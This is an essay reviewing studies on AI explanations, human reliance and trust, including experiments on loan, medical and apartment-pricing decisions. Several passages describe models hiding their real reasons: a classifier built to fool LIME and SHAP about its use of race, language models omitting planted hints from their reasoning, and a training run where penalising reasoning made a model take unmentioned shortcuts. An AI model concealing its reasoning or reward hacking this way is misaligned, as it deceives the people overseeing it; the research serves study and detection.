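But a fuller display may not improve decisions for everyone. Suppose a bank's system is right about 90% of ordinary loan applicants but only 30% of seasonal workers, because it treats their winter breaks as unemployment. If loan officers responded to a fuller display as the car buyers did, their accuracy would rise by about eight points for ordinary applicants and fall by about three for seasonal workers. The bank's overall accuracy would improve, even though seasonal workers, whom the system already often misjudged, would be worse off.

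### The average over many experiments

The used-car result comes from only one experiment. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made either-or decisions. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Nearly all of this benefit came from the advice, since people who also had explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

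The standard deviation of participants' accuracy in the used-car experiment was 11.5 percentage points. With that spread, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is about one more correct decision in a hundred, and a gain of 0.52 is about six.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for flaws that could distort its result, such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. Explanations added 0.05 standard deviations in the soundest studies, which was not significant, and 0.28 in the weakest. Without the weakest studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. A small benefit is still possible, since the confidence interval for the soundest studies ran from −0.04 to 0.14.

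The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Lists or highlights of the factors behind an output added 0.11, similar past cases added 0.07, and statements of what would have changed the output subtracted 0.02. The average measures only final accuracy. By the formula, a gain of this size could come entirely from people following correct advice more often, without getting better at catching errors.

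The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% of the time with an AI system's prediction. When they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction, they were right 88.5% of the time, which was not a significant improvement.

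*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports another experiment, in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions strongly influenced their choices, but adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

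### Missing a large error

Averages over many decisions can hide what happens in the few cases where a system goes badly wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied such cases in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a simple model that added up an amount for each feature. Some could see the whole calculation, such as the $350,000 added for every bathroom and the $1,000 for every square foot, while others saw none of it. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

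The model did not account for how many bathrooms an apartment could sensibly have, and the researchers used this obvious weakness to test whether people would notice a large error. Near the end of the first experiment, they showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high.

People who could see the calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no real selling price. They also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who saw the calculation estimated its price less accurately than those who did not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

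Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they tested this by showing some participants a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants moved further from the model's price, and seeing the calculation no longer made a difference. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the calculation again corrected the model's error less than those who didn't see it.

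The visible calculation did help the researchers. They knew which apartments the model would misprice because they could see how much it added for each bathroom, and they say identifying those apartments would have been harder with a black box. They had time to study the model as a whole and were looking for its weaknesses, while the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

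### Biased advice about patients

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 457 clinicians resist bad advice. Doctors might be expected to do this better than online volunteers, especially when they can see what the advice rests on. According to the medical magazine The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

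The researchers gave 226 of the clinicians AI predictions with image-based explanations and gave the other 231 the predictions alone. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from a model the researchers had made systematically biased.

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher with the ordinary model and its explanations than without assistance, a figure that combines the effects of the advice and the explanations. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3%, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm. This makes explanations difficult to defend as a safeguard, because the participants were trained and the errors were of the kind explanations are supposed to help catch. However, the participants were reading written cases, and a clinician at the bedside could order another test.

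### Reasons as persuasion

A convincing explanation might make people more likely to follow advice, whether or not the advice is right. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They had 72 experts and 156 non-experts screen 48 entries to a real competition for ideas on health equity (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *The Future of Decision-Making*). One group worked alone, another saw whether the language model GPT-4 would pass or fail each entry, and a third also saw the model's written reasons.

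Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Those who saw the written reasons complied more than those who saw only the verdict. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group working alone, but screeners shown the reasons decided no better than those shown only the verdict. Lane and colleagues found that people complied more when the reasons were persuasive and the judgements on different criteria fitted together. They also found signs that the reasons led screeners to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

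An early-stage idea has no agreed right answer, so we can't sort these decisions into the four outcomes as we can the used-car decisions. The result is still informative, because the screeners gave weight to the written reasons and did not benefit from them.

Explanations may also both help and mislead the same people. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with AI support, with or without an explanation of which features had mattered. The explanations directly reduced the harm from bad advice. But they also made people see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both perceptions led them to take more bad advice.

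If that is right, an average effect near zero could result from two real effects that cancel out, and a designer might keep the first while reducing the second. The evidence for the second effect is weaker because the researchers varied only the explanations. They had to infer the influence of trust and responsibility from correlations between people's attitudes and decisions.

### Choosing not to see the reasons

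All these experiments showed participants the system's reasons, but at work a user often has to click to see them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) let participants choose whether to see the reasons. In the main experiment, they acted as loan officers for a private American lender that was making real $10,000 loans. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people took part and that each saw pairs of unemployed applicants. In each pair, the AI rated one applicant's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%.

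In a lending experiment reported in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Some participants earned a bonus only if the loan was repaid, while others got a fixed payment. The bonus group was more eager to see the scores and less eager to see the explanations. When the explanation was presented as a check on fairness, the bonus group was about ten percentage points more likely to skip it.

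People with money at stake seem to have preferred not to learn that their profitable choice might be discriminatory. When Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference between the two groups almost vanished, so these people were not simply saving time.

They had some reason to expect that the knowledge would affect them. When an explanation revealed that the AI had marked applicants down for being women or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. The shift towards treating the two applicants equally was 7.4 percentage points, according to a summary of *Preference for explainable AI* on the website Altiorem. Participants overrode the AI because they thought its forecast was unfair to act on, even though it might have been accurate, so these were not corrective overrides in the sense of the formula.

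A second experiment dealt with accuracy alone. Participants considered an applicant whom the AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. Chan asked how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. He then told them that the applicant had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate, information the AI did not have. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was behind the label, the label was probably wrong.

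Instead, they offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only after someone had walked them through the logic. Similarly, the loan officer who knows that her applicant works at a campsite every summer could find the error by combining that knowledge with the system's reason, but she may not realize that the reason is worth asking for.

### A test in which reasons helped

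The results are not all discouraging. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI system suggested an answer to each question and was right on six. Some students saw only the suggestion, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model. Because each question had several possible answers, the researchers counted an AI error as caught only if the student chose the correct answer.

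| Students saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Suggestion and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Unlike with the used cars, both rates rose, as transparency's defenders hope. This was also the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Students who instead saw explanations by human experts scored 55.5%.

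The students' advantage in final accuracy was statistically significant. The evidence on caught errors is less certain because each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports exactly the same test result for caught errors as for final accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

The same research team got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. Students who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of wrong suggestions, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between the groups were not significant. In a separate study, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their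 confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but it rose significantly when they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written problem, but that to use one on a picture, a reader has to translate it back into shapes. Another likely reason is that students can check each step of the explanation against the question, much as people could follow a drawn route through a maze. The two tasks also used different AI models, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered.

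### Whether anyone understood the system

A defender of transparency can object that people who understand a system can catch its errors, but that a coloured patch on an X-ray or a list of factors may not have given anyone in these experiments that understanding. On this view, the failures show that current explanations are poor. Sarah Jabbour interprets her own results similarly in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, where she says that researchers still have much to do to build explanations that clinicians can understand. The visual puzzles also support the objection, since students there became more confident but no better at solving the problem.

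Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured a kind of understanding by asking participants to guess a model's prediction before seeing it. People who saw the full calculation of a model with only two features guessed best, so they understood how it worked. But they were no better at correcting its large errors, and in three of the four experiments people who could see the calculation were worse at this.

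The defender can fairly answer that knowing a rule is different from knowing when it fails. Someone can learn that each bathroom adds $350,000 and never ask whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment is worth that much. Researchers could test this better by teaching people where a system goes wrong and why, confirming that they have learned it, and then counting how often they override the system to correct its errors. The studies here did not do this, so they don't show whether this knowledge would help.

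A system could also teach people to do the task themselves. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) compared chatbots that gave users instructions, answers, or both, and studied the effects on performance and overreliance. Following instructions takes longer than getting an answer, but users who have worked through a problem can compare their own work with the chatbot's solution. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) questions the common assumption in American policy that accountability is safe as long as a person reviews what the AI produces.

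The objection is a better defense of understanding as an ideal than of current practice. A bank or hospital that adds explanations to its system today will mostly use the kinds that researchers have already tested, so it has little reason to expect its staff to catch more errors unless the explanations let them check the answer.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to make users commit to their own answer before they see the system's. A doctor who has already diagnosed heart failure will notice if the system's diagnosis is pneumonia, and the disagreement gives her a reason to look again. She also examines the patient's details before any advice or explanation can distract her.

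Some evidence suggests that deciding first helps people catch a model's errors. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people price all the apartments before learning that there was a model. This time, people who saw the model's calculation corrected its large errors about as well as people who did not. The researchers think that making their own estimates led people to notice the odd apartments. But they had also changed other parts of the procedure, including the amount of practice, and everyone in this experiment decided first. The results therefore show that seeing the calculation need not do harm, but they do not directly show that deciding first helps.

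*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier studies in which some people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In one, people who decided first accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. In another, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often. In the third, people who decided first performed better than people who got an explanation. Only the first result shows that people caught more of the AI's errors. The radiologists might have rejected good advice as well as bad, and the better performance in the third study could have come from following more correct advice.

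Spillner and colleagues then ran their own test and got the opposite result. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge which of 15 students were likely to drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately. The other half decided first, then saw the prediction and could change their minds. Within each half, some participants also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction.

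People who decided first were more likely to accept wrong predictions, with or without explanations. Their odds of doing so were about 1.6 times as high (p = 0.001). They had also spent longer on the task, so they were not simply careless. On average, their first answers were right 67% of the time. Across all participants, the final answers were right 73% of the time, the same as the AI.

The stakes were imaginary. The researchers chose the AI's mistakes at random and built its explanations with simple rules, so the explanations couldn't reveal any pattern in the mistakes. Participants also got no feedback until the end, so they couldn't learn when to trust themselves over the AI. Real users might be better off in all these respects, though loan officers often work without feedback too.

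Users who decide before seeing the system's answer can tell when they disagree with it, but not who is right. In the student experiment, people could settle a disagreement only by looking at the same table again, and the AI was slightly more accurate than they were. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer about a third of the time. A doctor who can order a test, or a loan officer who can call an employer, could make better use of a disagreement.

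A compromise would be to ask users for a first decision only when it is most likely to help. Spillner and colleagues suggest doing so when confidence is low, which would save users time on routine cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to flag unusual cases, and hiding the first model's workings until the user asks for them. Their fourth experiment gives some support for flagging, but the researchers wrote the warnings themselves and knew which apartments would mislead the model. A bank would have to build a detector that flags the campsite worker's file as unusual before anyone has noticed that the system misreads it.

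## Whether the reasons shown are the real ones

A bank's AI system refuses a loan to a campsite worker, and the loan officer's screen gives a gap in the worker's employment as the reason. The officer finds this convincing because the gap is real and lenders worry about gaps. But if the refusal came mainly from the applicant's postcode, the explanation is unfaithful, and the officer couldn't tell this from how sensible it sounds.

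False reasons are common partly because many systems produce the output and the explanation separately. Sometimes a second program analyzes a finished model from outside and reports which inputs seem to matter. A language model can explain its own answer, but the explanation may leave out something that shaped the answer.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a finished model

One well-known method of explaining a model from outside is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It needs no access to the model's workings and explains one output at a time:

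1. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, such as the same applicant without the employment gap.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted results, usually one that adds an amount for each factor, and reports the largest amounts as the reasons.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a bank's model gives a risk score of 50 to applicants who have both an employment gap and a large card debt, and 10 to everyone else. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 20. If all the copies count equally, the best-fitting formula adds 20 points for the gap and 20 for the debt:

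| Version of the applicant | Model's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap and debt (the real applicant) | 50 | 40 |
| Gap only | 10 | 20 |
| Debt only | 10 | 20 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |

An applicant who reads that her debt added 20 points will expect paying it off to lower her score to 30, which is still a refusal. Her score would actually fall to 10, and she would get the loan. Weighting the closer copies more heavily doesn't solve this, because the formula can only add amounts together, while the model responds to a combination. With weights of 1 for the real applicant, ½ for each copy with one change and ¼ for the copy with two, the formula adds about 27 points per factor, so she would still expect a refusal.

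SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline among the factors. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Here the baseline is 10. Whether the gap or the debt comes first, the first factor adds nothing and the second adds 40. Each factor therefore gets half of the 40-point difference, although neither adds 20 points in either order. These figures are correct averages, but they mislead an applicant who takes them as a forecast of what would happen if she paid off the debt.

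Both methods can also have the model score applicants who could not exist. If a program changes age and length of employment independently, it may create a 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The model was trained on real applicants, so its score for this one reveals little about how it treats them. LIME also chooses its copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different reasons.

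### Explanations that conceal the use of race

LIME and SHAP explain a model's prediction mostly by testing how the model responds to altered copies of a record. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish real records from altered copies and built it into a model. The model used race to make predictions from criminal defendants' real records, but switched to an irrelevant feature when it received altered copies. The explanations could therefore present the irrelevant feature as the main reason even though race determined the predictions for real people. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

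Only a lender that meant to deceive would build such a model. The demonstration matters mainly to regulators and auditors, who can't rule out discrimination by reading explanations that the lender's software produced. They can instead compare outcomes for real applicants from different groups, which this trick does not hide.

In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied a model that used race and gender to recommend whether defendants should get bail. Without changing the model, they wrote simple rules that reproduced most of its decisions but mentioned neither race nor gender. They could do this because other facts about the defendants correlated with both. People with legal training who saw these rules were much more willing to trust the model than people who saw rules that included race and gender. An explanation can therefore match nearly all of a model's outputs and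 still be wrong about how the model reached them.

### Testing a language model with a planted hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This seems more promising than an explanation from outside the model, because the reasoning can contribute to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. If the question also affects the answer directly, the reasoning may look sound but not be what produced the answer. Researchers can check for this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

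A more common test uses a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 language models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with various hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, for example. If the model switched to C, Young counted it as influenced, and another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The result is a rate:

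**faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers**

In 2025, the research behind Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rates a year later ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and averaged 69.7% over 10,276 switched answers. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The kind of hint made a large difference:

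| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% |

The models most often left out the two kinds of hint most likely to occur in ordinary work. A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion may mention that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. If the model agrees, its reasoning may cite only the symptoms, and the doctor will mistake her colleague's guess, repeated by the model, for independent confirmation.

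The increase since 2025 does not show that models' stated reasons have become more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study. Classifying the same answers with a different procedure raised Young's average from 69.7% to 82.6%. These figures are better for comparing models within a study than for estimating how often any model's reasons are faithful.

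Users who see only the final answer learn much less. Young searched for keywords that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A hospital that shows doctors a summary and discards the reasoning may lose the only mention of what influenced the answer.

### What the hint test can miss

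An unsure model may switch to the hinted answer by chance, in which case it would be right not to give the hint as a reason. *CRoS* (2026) makes such chance matches less likely by using open-ended questions and counting only those the model answers correctly without the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to consider a fact it would otherwise have overlooked, and that fact might produce the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete but not false. This is a good defence of the model, but it doesn't help a doctor who needs to know that her colleague's opinion influenced the answer.

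Tests that use multiple-choice hints may also make models' reasoning look less faithful than it is on harder work. A model can copy the hinted letter without reasoning, but it may need its written steps to solve a long calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. It also cites evidence that models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

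In other respects the usual test is too easy, because the hint is in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked them about contested matters. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, as it would if the model had looked up the user's emails. Some versions stated the preference, while others left the model to infer it.

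When their answers matched the preference, all 15 models acknowledged tailoring them less often if the information came through a tool than if it came in the user's message, and less often if they had to infer the preference than if it was stated. Some answers may have matched by coincidence, since each question had only two sides. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in acknowledgment between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often adopted preferences from the user's message without acknowledging it. A bank whose system retrieves files by itself therefore can't assume that asking for sources will make the system's stated reasons complete.

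### Checking an explanation by changing the input

Researchers who plant a hint know what they added, but a loan officer usually has no such knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what happens when someone changes the input.

In one case, the researchers asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to describe a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code would return a number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts the model gave the range as 2 to 9. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although they were not the maximum and minimum. To test whether these names had misled the model, the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", and the model made the error only once in 30 attempts.

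The same approach lets researchers compare methods of explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system the record of a model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the input would alter that behaviour. They then added three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour. The descriptions often included both the relevant part of the input and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. Examining a model's internal activity with these tools therefore does not necessarily reveal the real reasons for its behaviour.

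Training models to predict how such changes would affect their own answers helped more, and the improvement extended to kinds of input they had not practised on. Developers can check these predictions by making the change, so they could use this training without first knowing the true cause of every output.

### When developers penalise the reasoning

Training can also make written reasons less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

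Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If shortcuts themselves rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the words in the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

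In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But a bank could make the same mistake by training its system to avoid mentioning postcodes in refusals. The system might then mention postcodes less often while still refusing just as many applications because of them.

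### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that if a second model built to explain the first matched it perfectly, the first would be unnecessary. If the two don't match, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and users can't tell which. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* similarly concludes that such an explanation is either unfaithful to the original model or of unknown faithfulness.

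This goes slightly too far, because an explanation that describes only one of a complex model's responses can still be entirely true. For example, it may be true that the model would have approved an applicant's loan if she had no card debt. But someone has to run the model without the debt to establish that, whereas a loan officer can work out the answer herself if the model is readable.

Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from a Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that can use more than a hundred facts about a person and whose owner keeps its workings secret.

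In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) found that a medical model could be readable without losing accuracy. Their model predicted which pneumonia patients would die by adding up a separate, visible effect for each factor and for some pairs of factors. It ranked patients by risk slightly better than a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is too complex to read. The visible effects also revealed that asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

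Both comparisons come from researchers who develop readable models, and both use tables of meaningful facts, such as age and medical history. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for such data. With images, speech and free text, large neural networks are far more accurate than any model a person could read in full, and nobody has a readable substitute for a general language model. A bank that scores applicants from a table of facts should therefore try a readable model first and measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose. A hospital that wants help interpreting scans may have to choose between accuracy and readability.

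Users may also miss a readable model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people exactly how a model calculated apartment prices, and this sometimes made them worse at correcting its large errors. Experts found the asthma pattern because they examined the whole model before anyone relied on it.

### What a user may infer

An officer who doesn't know whether an explanation is faithful can still check the facts it cites. If the reason shown for a refusal is an employment gap, she can call the campsite to ask whether the applicant works there every summer. If the record is wrong, she should correct it and run the score again, whether or not the gap caused the refusal.

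She should be much more careful about what the explanation leaves out. Suppose an irrelevant remark in the file sways 10 of every 100 outputs, and the system mentions the remark only when it has had this effect. If the written reasoning mentions the influence 70% of the time, close to Young's average, then 93 outputs don't mention the remark, and three of those were swayed by it. The chance that the remark swayed an output therefore falls from 10% to about 3% when the reasoning doesn't mention it. If she sees only final answers, which mention the influence about 29% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. She can't do this calculation for the bank's system unless someone has measured how often it discloses such influences.

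To find out whether the employment gap mattered, she or the bank's technical staff can remove it from a copy of the file and run the score again. If the new score falls below the cutoff for refusal, the gap was necessary for that decision, even if the explanation gave a different reason. If the applicant is still refused, the gap may have counted anyway. For example, a model that refuses anyone with either an employment gap or a large debt would still refuse an applicant with both if only one were removed. To discover that either was enough, the staff would have to remove each separately and then both together.

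## Whether trust needs transparency or only a good record

A loan officer who doesn't know why a system refused an applicant might still be right to follow its decision. If the system had judged 10,000 earlier applicants and had nearly always been right, that record would be a reason to trust it. Some philosophers hold that a good enough record justifies using AI even for high-stakes decisions, while others hold that people also need to understand why the system produces its outputs.

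### Trust that matches reliability

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See, gives the standard account of how people should trust a system. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and say it should also be specific, varying with the task and changing as the system's performance does.

Suppose a bank's system judges 95% of salaried applicants correctly and 60% of seasonal workers, who make up a tenth of applicants. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. An officer who expects 91.5% accuracy for every applicant has calibrated trust on average, but she trusts the system slightly too little with salaried applicants and far too much with seasonal workers.

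In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trusting an AI system as believing it will keep to a particular "contract", such as predicting defaults correctly or not discriminating by race, and accepting the risk that it won't. They consider a person's trust warranted only if it comes from the system's actual ability to keep the contract. Researchers could test this by secretly making the system worse and seeing whether the person's trust falls.

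Trust can turn out well without being warranted. A developer with a large budget may produce both an accurate model and an attractive interface, so a user who judges systems by their interfaces will sometimes choose an accurate one. But she would trust the system just as much if the developer broke the model without changing the interface.

An experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach came close to this test. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reports that participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Other participants were shown how accurate the model had actually been. They then agreed with it about 75% of the time if it had been right in 55% of cases, and 85–90% of the time if it had always been right, so a 45-point difference in accuracy changed agreement by only 10 to 15 points.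 Some of this agreement was not reliance, since people can reach the same answer as a model on their own. Still, participants responded to the model's record much less than calibrated trust would require.

### Seeing how a system reasons and how it performs

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which rests on how a system reasons, from extrinsic trust, which rests on how it performs. A patient might trust a doctor because the doctor cites respected studies, or because the doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses.

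Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the system actually reasons, and that reasoning has to match her own idea of good reasoning. An explanation alone is not enough. A layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease without knowing whether the branches made medical sense, so she would have no intrinsic ground for trusting the tree.

Extrinsic trust requires a good record and a sound way of establishing it. The evidence may come from experts who have examined the system, from test cases with known answers, or from results in actual use. According to Jacovi and colleagues, test data support trust in future outputs only under certain conditions:

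- The data are correct and represent the cases in which people will use the system.
- The process that generated the data has not changed much since.
- The measure of success captures what people want from the system.

An explanation can increase warranted trust in a system without making the system more accurate. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that does no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. If an explanation shows which kinds of cases the model tends to get right, users can rely on the model in those cases and ignore it in others. However, a table of the model's accuracy on each kind of case would serve the same purpose, so the example supports transparency in general more than it supports explanations.

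The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that we should want well-placed trust rather than more trust. To place trust well, people need information about who is trustworthy and a way to assess it. She doubted that publishing more would achieve this, partly because people who know their words will become public may write less candidly. On her view, a one-page result from an auditor whose independence a loan applicant can check may help her more than a 300-page technical report she can't assess.

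O'Neill's point applies to records too. If a company announces that its system is 95% accurate but releases neither the test nor its results, users have only the company's word. A record that nobody outside the company can examine is a poor basis for trust, so even people who think a good record is enough need some transparency. Users don't have to examine the record themselves. Patients, for example, rely on regulators to read the trials of the medicines they take.

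Some philosophers see a deeper conflict, because trusting someone seems to involve not checking up on them. An officer who re-examines every output doesn't appear to trust the system, even if she can see how it works. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Fosters Trust in AI*, call this idea trust as anti-monitoring. They argue that explanations can still support trust if they help justify relying on a system with less monitoring. For example, an officer might study a system's reasons for three months, find them sound for salaried applicants, and stop checking those cases. She would trust the system with them and keep monitoring it for the rest. A good record could justify the same decision. Either way, she would be less likely to notice if the system got worse.

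### Whether transparency makes people trust more

Developers often recommend explanations as a way to win users' trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results, and it is weak by the thresholds they give. Results also varied across the studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one system. The selection of studies is also in some doubt, because the review excluded qualitative studies yet reports that 30 of the 90 measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation.

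Experiments differ on whether transparency increases trust. In one experiment described in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review, people trusted a program more when text and graphics showed them how it reached its decisions. In another, which simulated military target detection, the degree of transparency made no significant difference. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which people with more insight into an automated system gave it higher trust ratings and used it more accurately.

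Openness can also reduce trust. According to *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, freedom-of-information rules have often failed to increase citizens' trust in government and have sometimes reduced it. Experiments in South Korea and the Netherlands found that government transparency had mixed and partly negative effects.

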